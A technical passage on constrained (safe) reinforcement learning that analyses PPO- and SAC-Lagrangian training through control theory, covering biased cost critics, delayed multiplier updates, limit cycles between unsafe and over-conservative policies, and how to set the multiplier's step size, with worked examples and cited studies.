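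Long episodes can add much more delay. If 4,000 simulated robots run in parallel and each takes 25 steps between updates, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 40 updates. Its total cost then reflects the behaviour of 40 successive policies, which are about 20 updates old on average when the episode ends. In the running example ($S = 50$, $T = 20$, $K = 0.001$), a dead time of 20 updates left a phase margin of only 7 degrees. The program could avoid the wait by multiplying the latest batch's cost per step by 1,000, but this estimate is wrong if the robots are all at the same stage of their episodes and hazards are more common at some stages than at others.

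### The two roles of the cost critic

PPO-Lagrangian uses the cost critic only for the policy gradient, but some off-policy methods also use it to move λ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, give a clear example in their toolkit SafeRL-Kit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K\,(\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s, \pi(s))] - d)\bigr).$$

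Here $Q_C$ is the critic's estimate of future cost, and the average is over states from the replay buffer. The critic is now the feedback loop's sensor, like the speedometer in cruise control.

The policy gradient depends on differences between actions, so a critic that puts every action's cost 10 units too low leaves the comparison between them unchanged. When the critic is used as a sensor for the dual update, its estimate must be at the correct level, because the update compares it with a fixed limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between reward and cost. A poor reward estimate can still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, but a slightly wrong cost estimate can move λ in the wrong direction. For example, if the limit is 25, the true cost is 24 and the estimate is 26, λ rises when it should fall.

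Wu and colleagues add that even a small error can produce a "completely wrong" λ, because the best λ for a fixed policy is infinite when the estimate is above the limit and zero when it is below. But with $K = 0.001$, a dual update raises λ by only 0.001 for an error of this kind. The error matters if it persists, because the integrator keeps adding it.

When the sensor is accurate, integral action can make up for some of the critic's errors in the policy gradient. If the critic understates every difference in cost by half, the policy gradient penalises cost half as strongly as λ implies. The measured cost stays above the limit until λ has roughly doubled, which takes extra time, and then the loop settles at the limit. If the critic ranks the actions wrongly, no value of λ will correct the ranking.

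The limit usually applies to the undiscounted cost of an episode, while the critic predicts discounted cost, so the limit has to be converted before the two are compared. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is an average of 0.025 per step, which corresponds to a discounted value of 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The conversion is accurate only if cost is spread evenly over the episode.

### A slow sensor and a biased sensor

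Adding a slow sensor to the two-equation model gives three equations. Let $\hat J$ be the sensor's reading and $T_s$ its response time:

$$T_s\,\hat J' = J - \hat J, \qquad T\,J' = -(J - J_0 + S\lambda), \qquad \lambda' = K\,(\hat J - d).$$

At rest, $\hat J = J = d$, so the loop can settle only at the correct cost. The approach to it is different. With $x = \hat J - d$, the equations combine into

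$$T\,T_s\,x''' + (T + T_s)\,x'' + x' + KS\,x = 0.$$

Trying a swing of constant size, $x = \sin\omega t$, and matching the sine and cosine parts gives $\omega^2 = 1/(T\,T_s)$ and $KS = (T+T_s)/(T\,T_s)$. The swings therefore die out only if

$$KS < \frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{T_s}.$$

$T$ and $T_s$ are interchangeable in this condition, so a slow sensor destabilises the loop as much as an equally slow policy. With $T = 20$ and $S = 50$, a sensor with $T_s = 20$ makes the swings permanent at $K = 0.002$, with each cycle lasting about 126 updates. The sensor's reading swings only 71% as far as the real cost, so a plot of the reading understates the swings.

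Suppose the sensor responds immediately but reads $b$ units too low. The dual update becomes $\lambda' = K(J - b - d)$, so λ stops changing when $J = d + b$. The bias does not affect the damping.

| Sensor | Final cost with a limit of 25 | Final λ | Swings at $K = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and immediate | 25 | 1.50 | halve every 28 updates |
| Accurate but slow, $T_s = 20$ | 25 | 1.50 | halve every 113 updates |
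| Immediate but 10 units too low | 35 | 1.30 | halve every 28 updates |

The bias is hard to detect from the loop's own logs, because the estimated cost settles at exactly 25 and λ is steady, just as in a successful run. Only a separate set of test episodes would show that the real cost is 35. Integral action brings the estimated cost to the limit, but it does not correct any difference between the estimate and the real cost.

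Over a short stretch of training, slow and biased sensors can look alike. A slow sensor reads too low while the cost is rising and too high while it is falling, whereas a biased sensor is off in the same direction throughout. A critic can be both slow and biased, and its bias can change as the policy does.

### Why cost critics tend to read low

Cost critics tend to underestimate when λ is positive, because policy updates then favor actions with a low estimated cost, and these are disproportionately actions whose cost the critic has underestimated by chance. If two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the lower of the two estimates is on average about 8.9.

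Bootstrapping then compounds the error. If each step underestimates the cost by 0.01, the total underestimate is $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.0 at γ = 0.99, which is 40% of the discounted limit of 2.5. If this estimate is used to update λ, the loop settles at a true discounted value of 3.5, which corresponds to an episode cost of 35.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, stopped using the critic's average estimate to update λ because its bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. The agent was based on SAC and learned from camera images. Known remedies for biased critics did not help. The researchers attribute the bias to the camera's limited view, off-policy data and one-step bootstrapping. They publish no results for the failed version, so the evidence is their reported experience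 rather than a controlled comparison.

They then updated λ using the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode and used the critic only for the policy gradient. On six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds each, the agent ended with a safe policy on all but one, where a four-legged robot's cost finished slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot substantially safer but reduced its reward. In the control view, λ was probably still rising when the first run ended, because an accurate integral controller cannot settle above the limit.

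Wu and colleagues measured the bias during SAC-Lagrangian training on two example tasks by comparing the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy exceeded the cost limit. They then trained several critics from different starting weights and used the average of their estimates plus $k$ times the standard deviation, which raises the estimate most where the critics disagree most. They also added an augmented Lagrangian, which acts like a proportional term.

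Their ablations nearly separate bias from oscillation. With $k = 0$, the policy violated the limit much more often, and on two navigation tasks it never learned to satisfy the limit. With the margin but no augmented Lagrangian, performance oscillated severely. This is consistent with the table above, in which correcting a sensor's bias does not improve the damping. The ablations do not show that a slow critic caused the oscillation, since integral control of a slow policy can oscillate even with a perfect sensor.

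The results from SafeRL-Kit are harder to interpret. Its limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost corresponds to a cost on about 0.1% of steps. In tests after training, the off-policy Lagrangian method incurred cost on between 0.03% and 27% of steps across six tasks, and exceeded 0.1% on five of them. The critic may have underestimated the cost, or the multiplier may not have finished rising, since λ started at zero with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the policy's. Zhang and colleagues do not report the critic's error, so the results are compatible with both explanations.

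Newer measurements show that the bias also occurs in on-policy methods. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes. They tested the PID version of the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which handles the limit without a learned multiplier. The critics in both methods underestimated cost throughout training in several environments. This consistency suggests a real bias, because a critic that was only slow to update would sometimes have overestimated cost.

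Gao and colleagues call underestimation of cost a key cause of violations during training. In the PID method as Stooke and colleagues designed it, λ follows measured episode cost, so a critic that underestimates cost should not shift the equilibrium. It could still cause violations before training reaches that equilibrium if it underestimated the cost of dangerous actions more than that of safe ones. To correct the underestimation, Gao and colleagues store recently visited unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. They report far fewer violations at a similar reward. The extra cost raises estimates both overall and for dangerous states relative to safe ones, so it changes the policy gradient, which a uniform bias would not.

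Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name underestimated cost as a reason why off-policy methods break their limits. Their method discards the lowest parts of the critics' predicted cost distributions. They also note that an off-policy agent may explore more while collecting data than its final policy would, so the cost it incurs in training can differ from the cost of the final policy. To control the training cost, they adjust how far the agent may explore according to measured costs in the most recent part of the replay buffer. Their other safeguard against high-cost exploration relies on the critics, and they acknowledge that it works poorly early in training, when the critics are unreliable.

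### Multipliers that trail the policy

In their 2026 work on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues write that adjustments to the multiplier lag behind rapid changes in the policy's safety, so training alternates between violations and over-conservative policies. Part of this lag is the integrator's own quarter cycle, which would exist even with instant measurements. Their system also has several other sources of lag.

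The critic is the sensor, and its replay buffer holds 2 million of the run's 4 million steps. The program updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps. If the target networks move by the usual 0.5% per step, a cost change that affects all states takes 20,000 steps, or 100 multiplier updates, to reach 63% of its size in the critic's estimates. At each update, the multiplier network takes only five small training steps towards its new target, which adds a lag inside the controller.

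To reduce the delay, they add a quadratic penalty that responds to the critic's current estimate without waiting for the stored multiplier to adjust. This shortens the controller's lag but not the critic's, because the penalty uses the same estimate. To counter underestimation of the cost, they use the higher of two critics' estimates.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, and all the Lagrangian methods used SAC as their base. Both the single-multiplier version and a multiplier network trained by ordinary gradient ascent oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillations but often lowered reward. The new method was the steadiest and had the best overall balance of reward and cost. Replacing its regression step with gradient ascent made the oscillations worse.

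That last comparison changes the update rule but not the critic, the buffer or the update interval, so it supports the argument for regression without measuring the effect of delay. Roy, Hogewind, Wu and their colleagues do not vary delay alone in their experiments either. A direct test would fix $K$ and the policy's settings and compute the dual update from the cost measured 5, 10 or 20 updates earlier. With the constants of the running example, the model predicts that the swings would stop dying out at a delay of about 23 updates.

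## When training cycles between unsafe and over-conservative policies

In the delayed two-equation model, swings keep their size only at one exact dead time, about 23 updates in the running example. Sustained oscillation in real training, such as the swings in cost and multiplier that Stooke and colleagues saw throughout a run, cannot depend on hitting that exact value. Some loops settle into swings of a fixed size over a wide range of settings. Engineers call this a limit cycle, and no linear model can produce one.

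### Why a fixed size needs a nonlinearity

In a linear loop, doubling a solution gives another solution. If violations of 10, −6 and 3 can follow one another, so can violations of 20, −12 and 6. A loop that makes small swings grow therefore makes large ones grow by the same factor, without limit. At the exact boundary between growth and decay, swings persist at whatever size the starting point sets. In a limit cycle, smaller swings grow and larger ones shrink towards a fixed size, so the loop must respond differently to large swings than to small ones.

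Because neither λ nor the cost can fall below 0, growing oscillations can turn into a lasting cycle. Suppose the policy adapts at once, the cost is 45 at λ = 0 and falls by $S = 50$ per unit of λ, the limit is 25, and the multiplier's step size is $K = 0.05$. Then $KS = 2.5$, above the stability boundary of 2 for discrete updates. From λ = 0.38, the violation starts at 1, then changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.5 at each update, reaching −17.1 after seven updates. The next update would take λ to −0.11, but the floor stops it at 0. From then on, the cost alternates between 45 and 0, and λ between 0 and 1, for the rest of training. A run that starts at λ = 3 ends in the same cycle. The cost averages 22.5 rather than 25 because the floor on λ cuts short every downward update in the cycle.

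The bound on policy steps makes large swings harder to damp. In a very wide swing, the policy moves at its maximum speed nearly all the time and reverses only when the cost reaches the value that the current λ implies. Without dead time, this happens $1/(KS)$ updates before λ returns to its resting value, and the early reversal makes the swing shrink. Dead time delays the reversal by τ updates, so the swing grows if $KS\tau$ is above 1. With $K = 0.001$ and $S = 50$, very wide swings grow when the dead time exceeds 20 updates, while small swings with $T = 20$ die out at dead times up to 23. At a dead time of 22, a loop can therefore damp small disturbances but start to cycle after a large one, such as a constraint that switches on when the cost is far above the limit. Two runs with the same settings but different starting conditions could then end differently.

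### A price at which the policy flips

In all of these examples, the cost changes smoothly with λ until it reaches a floor, but in some tasks it jumps. Suppose an agent has two useful policies. The unsafe one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, and the safe one earns 4 at a cost of 0. When λ times the cost is subtracted from the reward, the policies score $10 - 50\lambda$ and 4, which are equal at λ = 0.12. The unsafe policy is therefore the best response when λ is below 0.12, and the safe one is best when λ is above it.

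With a cost limit of 25, the best solution uses each policy half the time, for a reward of 7 at a cost of 25. At λ = 0.12, every mixture of the two policies is a best response, so λ alone does not determine the right one. At any other λ, the best response is one of the two policies alone.

Now suppose $K = 0.0002$ and the policy switches 10 updates after λ crosses 0.12. The violation is always +25 or −25, so λ moves by 0.005 per update.

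| Updates | Policy in use | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | unsafe | 50 | rises from 0.12 to 0.17 |
| 10 to 20 | safe | 0 | falls from 0.17 to 0.12 |
| 20 to 30 | safe | 0 | falls from 0.12 to 0.07 |
| 30 to 40 | unsafe | 50 | rises from 0.07 to 0.12 |

The cycle then repeats. For half of each cycle the policy is at twice the limit, and for the other half it is over-conservative and gets 3 units less reward than the mixture.

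In general, suppose the violation is $+v$ under the unsafe policy and $-v$ under the safe one, and the policy switches τ updates after λ crosses the threshold. λ then overshoots the threshold by $Kv\tau$, takes τ updates to return, and overshoots by the same amount on the other side, so it oscillates with amplitude $Kv\tau$ and period 4τ. If the unsafe policy is instead $v_+$ above the limit and the safe one $v_-$ below it, the unsafe phase lasts $\tau(1 + v_-/v_+)$ updates and the safe phase $\tau(1 + v_+/v_-)$. If the limit in the example were 10, the unsafe phase would last 12.5 updates and the safe phase 50, and λ would move between 0.10 and 0.20.

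The step size $K$ affects only how far λ swings. With $K$ halved, λ swings between 0.095 and 0.145, but the cost still jumps between 50 and 0 every 20 updates. The cycle also continues without the dead time. Because λ changes in whole steps, one update moves it across the threshold and flips the policy, and the next moves it back, so the cost alternates between 50 and 0 with each update. The 4τ rule gives the same two-update period when τ is half an update.

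Randomness in the policy can soften the jump. Many algorithms, including SAC, add an entropy bonus, a reward for acting unpredictably. With a bonus of weight α, the best probability of choosing the unsafe policy becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(50\lambda - 6)/\alpha}},$$

so the cost, $50p$, slides from 50 to 0 as λ rises. At λ = 0.12 its slope gives a cost sensitivity of $S = 625/\alpha$. The stability condition for an instant policy with late feedback, $KS\tau < 1.57$, then requires α above about 0.8. With α = 1 the loop settles at the even mixture, and with α = 0.5 it cycles.

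*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out a jump on the controller's side too. If the policy stays fixed, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above, which control engineers call a bang-bang response. Gradient ascent avoids this jump by taking small steps. Yu and colleagues instead make λ a continuous function of the current batch. Their convergence proof requires the product of the policy's sensitivity to λ and λ's sensitivity to the policy to be below 1. Their bound on the policy's sensitivity is inversely proportional to the entropy weight, which agrees with the calculation above. However, because λ no longer accumulates violations, the loop settles exactly at the limit only if one of its constants matches the optimal multiplier, which nobody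 knows in advance.

Real policies do not flip in one go, since each update only shifts probability from one behaviour to the other. Under the natural policy gradient, a common theoretical update, the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of choosing the unsafe policy change at a rate proportional to its advantage:

$$z' = \eta\,(6 - 50\lambda), \qquad \lambda' = K\,(50p - 25).$$

The quantity $25\eta(\lambda - 0.12)^2 + K\bigl(50\ln(1+e^z) - 25z\bigr)$ stays constant along any solution, as differentiating it shows. The loop therefore oscillates without damping, and each cycle repeats at the same size. The starting point determines that size, so this is not a limit cycle in the strict sense. Updating the policy and λ simultaneously in finite steps makes the oscillations grow slowly.

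Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran almost this problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. One action earns reward, the other earns credit towards a requirement of 0.7, and the best policy takes the first action 30% of the time and the second 70%. A standard primal-dual method, which updates the policy and multiplier together, kept oscillating over 1,000 updates. For their step sizes, the equations above predict a period of about 46 updates for small swings, so the run was long enough for about 20 cycles. A version with an entropy bonus and a slight leak in the multiplier converged.

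### The average over training and the final policy

λ returns to the same value after every cycle, so the violations within a cycle must add up to zero, provided the floor at zero has not cut anything off. In the two-policy example the cost therefore averages exactly 25, and the reward averages 7, the best possible. Yet no policy along the way has a cost of 25. If training stops at an arbitrary update, the final policy is equally likely to have a cost of 50 or 0.

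Most convergence guarantees for these methods cover only the average over training. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that such guarantees hide the oscillation of individual policies. They add that a guarantee of convergence in the limit also helps little, because it allows arbitrarily slow progress and any amount of overshoot along the way.

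One way to use the average is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each episode. Lu and colleagues object to the memory this takes, and to the fact that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, while any single stored policy may violate it badly. In the example, one episode in two would still have a cost of 50. Averaging the network weights instead would require only one network, but Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) report in *ReLOAD* that this does not work for deep networks, because the averaged weights do not produce the averaged behaviour.

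Training with λ fixed at the right value may not solve the constrained problem. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that it does the scalarization fallacy. With λ fixed, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the constrained problem may require a stochastic one. They note an exception for extreme limits, where either the reward or the constraint dominates. The fallacy may be one reason why the fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues picked from their sweeps often missed the cost limit.

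Theorists have also changed the updates so that the last policy converges. One of two methods proposed by Ding and colleagues adds an entropy bonus to the policy and a leak to the multiplier. These supply damping but move the resting point slightly, so the researchers suggest tightening the constraint a little to make the final policy meet the original limit. For problems small enough to list every state, the method of Ding and colleagues needs at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ policy updates to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ for a related method, so halving the error multiplies their bound by about 11 instead of 64.

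The other method uses optimistic gradients, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. Moskovitz and colleagues, who also use them, illustrate the effect on a game in which one player picks $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to raise it. With a step size of η, ordinary simultaneous updates multiply the distance between $(x, y)$ and the solution at (0, 0) by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step, so at η = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 140 steps. The pair spirals inwards if both players use optimistic gradients, but circles the solution if only one does.

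Using an optimistic gradient on λ amounts to adding a proportional term of one particular strength. In this game, that strength stops the circling from growing but does not shrink it. A stronger proportional term would damp the circling, so the result does not rule out stabilising a run by changing only the λ update.

### Switching on purpose

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the switching as part of the finished agent. In their example, a monitoring task with three locations, the agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of the two outer locations and as much of the rest as possible at the middle one. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task. With one multiplier per outer location, however, an agent that responds optimally to the multipliers either stays at one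 of the outer locations forever or spends half its time in the middle. When both multipliers equal exactly 1, all policies are equally good, so the multipliers don't determine which to use.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the multipliers as part of what the agent observes. During training, the program draws multipliers at random and the policy learns the best response to each. The dual update runs only after training, while the agent is acting. Whenever the agent has spent too little time at a site, that site's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there. The researchers describe the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated shortfall, which is the running sum in an integral controller.

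The resulting behaviour provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $KB^2/2$, where $B$ bounds the size of a violation. For the two-policy example, with $K = 0.0002$ and $B = 25$, this bound is about 0.06 out of 7. The proof assumes that the policy is the best response to every multiplier.

The augmented policy's main advantage is a shorter delay, because it has already learned the other behaviour and switches to it as soon as λ crosses the threshold. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the three-location task for 400,000 short rollouts. The multiplier for one site passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until about 390,000, because it had to relearn a behaviour it had dropped. The multiplier kept rising during those 8,000 rollouts. The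 relearning time acts as τ in the 4τ rule, and it also makes each stretch of violation longer.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. This approach suits a monitoring robot because its requirements concern shares of time over a long period. Where one bad episode does lasting harm, a long-run average is the wrong target, even if the agent deliberately switches policies.

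A related method, Sauté (Sootla et al., 2022), constrains the cost of each episode. The agent observes how much of its cost budget remains, and the reward drops to minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes this as a way to satisfy the constraint almost surely, and replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one that is easier to analyse. In the two-policy example, if reward and cost accrued evenly over an episode and switching carried no penalty, an agent that observed its remaining budget would follow the unsafe policy for the first half of each episode and the safe one for the second half. Every episode would then have a cost of 25 and a reward of 7, with no cycling between episodes.

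### When the multiplier has accumulated too much

A long violation can also raise λ so far that the policy stays over-conservative for longer than the violation lasted. Suppose a policy has a cost of 150 for 100 updates under a limit of 25. With $K = 0.001$, λ climbs to 12.5. If the task needs a λ of only 1.5, the policy will then avoid nearly all cost, but λ can fall by at most 0.025 per update, so it takes at least 440 updates to come down. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports this rapid build-up when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the running sum with a weighted average of recent violations, which stays small but, like the leaky integrator, leaves some violation in place. Liu and colleagues' residual keeps the sum but lets it decay when the cost is far enough below the limit. With a scale of ρ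 = 0.6, a stored λ of 12.5 and a violation of −25, the quantity $\lambda + \rho(J-d)$ is −2.5, so the penalty on the policy drops to zero at once and the stored value starts to decay.

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) goes further and resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. The task was to train image classifiers that use only a set share of their connections, and the reset stopped the old multiplier from removing more connections than necessary. Resetting works if the constraint tends to stay satisfied when λ is zero. In the two-policy example, it would be harmful because the unsafe policy would return 10 updates after each reset, and λ would then need 24 updates to climb back to 0.12 and 10 more to take effect. The agent would be unsafe for 34 of every 44 updates, at an average cost of about 39.

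The floor prevents the opposite error, windup that leaves the stored sum far below zero after a long safe period. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) gives a proportional-integral controller the same protection by feeding the clipped multiplier back into the integrator. While the constraint is slack and the multiplier is at zero, the stored sum decays to zero instead of drifting down.

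### Telling a limit cycle from slow damping or noise

Moskovitz and colleagues published one of the clearest examples of sustained cycling, in a simulated two-legged walker trained to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Within individual runs, the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, and it often ended training at one of these extremes. The training curves looked stable when averaged over several seeds.

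Averaging over seeds can hide the cycling because runs with different seeds cycle out of step, so their swings partly cancel. If five runs each swing by $A$ around the limit with random timing, their mean typically swings by only $A/\sqrt5$, or about 45% as much. The spread between the runs stays wide. A flat mean with a wide band around it could therefore come from runs that all cycle or from runs that each settled at a different cost, and only the individual curves can show which.

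OmniSafe's documentation compares oscillation in PPO-Lagrangian, a PID version, a projection method called CUP and a PPO version of Sauté, trained on four tasks for 10 million steps with five seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian had the largest cost extremes and often exceeded the limit, while the PID version had much smaller extremes. The documentation attributes PPO-Lagrangian's oscillations to the difficulty of choosing its initial multiplier and learning rate.

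These results are good evidence that costs vary more under the plain dual update, but weaker evidence that they cycle. The plots show the distribution of all episode costs during training, pooled over seeds, after removing points more than three standard deviations from the mean. A distribution doesn't preserve the order of episodes, so a run that is unsafe early and then settles, a run that cycles to the end and a run with noisy episodes can all produce the same distribution. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) promise in *OmniSafe*, the paper that introduced the library, to release raw data from their tests. The time series for each seed would show whether costs cycle.

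The simplest check on a single run's curve is to compare successive peaks. In the running example with 20 updates of dead time, each peak is about 75% as high as the one before, whereas in a limit cycle the peaks stay level. The comparison needs several cycles. At 20,000 steps per update, 10 million steps give 500 updates, or only about three cycles of that loop, and noise in the cost estimates could easily hide the decline.

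Noise can also keep the cost oscillating in a stable loop with little damping, because the loop amplifies random errors near its natural frequency. These swings vary in height and timing, but over a short stretch they can look like a limit cycle. Larger batches shrink noise-driven swings but not a limit cycle.

Intervening on a run is more reliable than reading its curves. One test for a limit cycle is to copy a run halfway through and continue the copy with a different λ. The swings return to their old size in a limit cycle but fade again in a damped loop. Freezing λ at its average over a cycle helps identify the cause. If the cost depends smoothly on λ and the loop was unstable, the cost settles near the limit. If the policy flips at a threshold, the cost drifts to one extreme or stays at some arbitrary mixture. Changing $K$ also distinguishes these cases, as long as the delay stays the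 same. Halving $K$ lengthens the cycle of a smooth loop, but a loop with a flipping policy keeps its period and its cost swings, and only the swings in λ halve.

None of the published comparisons covered here includes these interventions, so outside small examples such as the three-location task, the evidence that training reaches true limit cycles comes from how the curves look.

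## Choosing the multiplier's step size

Convergence proofs require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, but common codebases set its step size $K$ far larger than the policy's by default.

### The slow multiplier of the convergence proofs

In the standard scheme, from *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005), the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. The critic therefore has time to become accurate before the policy changes much, and the policy has time to become nearly optimal for the current λ before λ changes much.

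If the policy is always the best response to λ, then λ is the only moving part. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the largest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian at λ. The envelope theorem, a result from mathematical economics that Borkar's analysis uses, gives its slope:

$$g'(\lambda) = -\bigl(J(\pi_\lambda) - d\bigr),$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best response. The policy also changes when λ does, but that adds nothing to the slope, because small changes to a best response leave the Lagrangian the same. The dual update is then ordinary gradient descent on $g$. For any one policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and $g$ is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is shaped like a bowl. Small enough steps reach the bottom of a bowl without crossing it.

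In the two-equation model, a policy that always gives the best response has a response time of $T = 0$. When $T$ is positive, the cost avoids oscillation if the damping ratio is at least 1, which means

$$\frac{1}{KS} \ge 4T.$$

The left side is the number of updates the multiplier would need to remove 63% of a violation if the policy responded at once. So the multiplier has to be at least four times slower than the policy.

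The argument fails if the best response jumps. In the two-policy example of the previous section, $g$ has a sharp corner at λ = 0.12, and λ keeps stepping back and forth across it at any fixed $K$.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the usual conditions on the policy step size $\eta_k$ and the multiplier step size $K_k$ at update $k$. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the updates can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that noise averages out. The ratio $K_k/\eta_k$ must also go to zero. For example, $\eta_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $K_k = 1/k$ meet these conditions, with a ratio of 0.06 at update 1,000 and 0.004 at update 1,000,000.

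Under these conditions, they prove that training converges with probability one to a fixed point, which may be only locally optimal. That point meets the cost limit if every local minimum of the cost does, but this assumption may not hold for a neural-network policy.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that the scheme takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below $\epsilon$. This matches an earlier bound for the same kind of algorithm without a constraint, so adding the multiplier update, the slowest of the three processes, does not change the order of the bound. Their proof assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features.

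### How long a slow multiplier leaves the policy unsafe

The running example has a cost of 100, a limit of 25, $S = 50$ and $T = 20$. With $K = 0.0001$, the multiplier is ten times slower than the policy, and the cost takes about 500 updates to come within 5 units of the limit. With $K = 0.00001$, it is 100 times slower, and the cost is still about 56 after 1,750 updates, which is how long Spoor and colleagues ran their experiments.

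Shrinking step sizes also make λ respond more slowly as training goes on. With $K_k = 1/k$, the first 1,000 step sizes add up to about 7.5, and adding another 7.5 takes about 1.8 million more updates. If the agent discovers a more rewarding and more dangerous behaviour late in training, λ can hardly rise in response.

Tessler and colleagues used a slow multiplier to train six simulated robots with PPO for a million steps each, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The multiplier's step size was 0.0000005 and the policy's was 0.0003, 600 times larger. They also reduced the multiplier's step size during training "in order to avoid oscillations", but each reduction was one part in a billion, which adds up to at most 0.1% over a run, so if anything prevented oscillation, it was the small starting value.

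Five of the robots ended with a torque between 24% and 27%, and a four-legged one ended at 15%. Without any penalty, the two-legged walker used only 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, so it hardly needed a multiplier. With the constraint, it ended at 25.2% torque and a reward of only 592. λ may have risen early in training, when torque was high, and then fallen too slowly, but a poor local optimum could also explain these results.

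For a separate grid-navigation task, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 instead of zero to shorten the initial wait. This helps if you already know roughly where λ should end up.

Stooke and colleagues object that a slow multiplier leads to many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Baelde gives the same reason for the fast defaults in published code, and adds that Borkar allowed for swapping the speeds of the policy and the multiplier.

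### The sweep of the integral gain

Stooke and colleagues tested how much the step size matters, using PPO on Safety Gym. The policy network had a memory component, and each iteration collected 128 steps from each of 104 parallel environments, 13,312 steps in total. They chose all controller settings by hand.

The main sweep used a four-legged robot with 12 joints that had to reach goals under a cost limit of 50. The sweep covered values of $K$ from below 0.0001 to above 0.1, first with the plain dual update and then with a proportional term of strength $K_P = 0.25$ or $K_P = 1$. Three repeats of the sweep used a simple point robot that had to reach goals (limit 25), a car that had to press buttons (limit 50) and the four-legged robot pressing buttons (limit 200).

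The safety score is the sum of the positive violations over all iterations of a run. A policy that is 30 units over the limit for ten iterations scores 300. Later iterations under the limit do not reduce this score, although they would reduce the sum in the dual update. Each point in the comparison of final return with this score is an average over four runs.

Under the plain dual update, a larger $K$ made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns also fell, so raising $K$ meant trading reward for safety during training. With a proportional term, most swings shrank to noise level once $K$ was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high while $K$ was below 0.1. The combined controller reached high returns at violation scores that the plain rule did not reach at any $K$.

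In all four tasks, the proportional term lowered the violation score for every $K$ below 0.1, and the integral term dominated above that. Each setting had only four runs, but the ordering was the same on three different robots, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Why a higher gain shrank the swings

The plain-rule result seems to contradict the model, in which a higher $K$ lowers the damping ratio and increases the overshoot. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle. The result and the model differ in how the violation begins.

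In the running example, the constraint switches on when the cost is already 75 over the limit. $K$ cannot reduce that first violation and affects only the cost after it. Stooke and colleagues instead started their agents from random weights. A robot that can barely walk touches few hazards, so its cost is low and λ stays at or near zero. As the robot learns to collect reward, $J_0$ (the cost it would have at λ = 0) rises and pushes the cost above the limit. How far the cost exceeds the limit depends on how quickly λ rises.

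To put a number on this, suppose the loop is at rest at the limit and $J_0$ jumps by $D$. The violation $x$ starts at zero and begins to rise at a rate of $D/T$, because the policy takes time to exploit its new opportunities. After that it obeys the same spring equation as before, with the solution

$$x(t) = \frac{D}{\sqrt{KST - \tfrac14}}\;e^{-t/2T}\sin(\omega_d t), \qquad \omega_d = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{KST - \tfrac14},$$

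if $KST$ is above 1/4. Setting the derivative to zero gives the highest violation:

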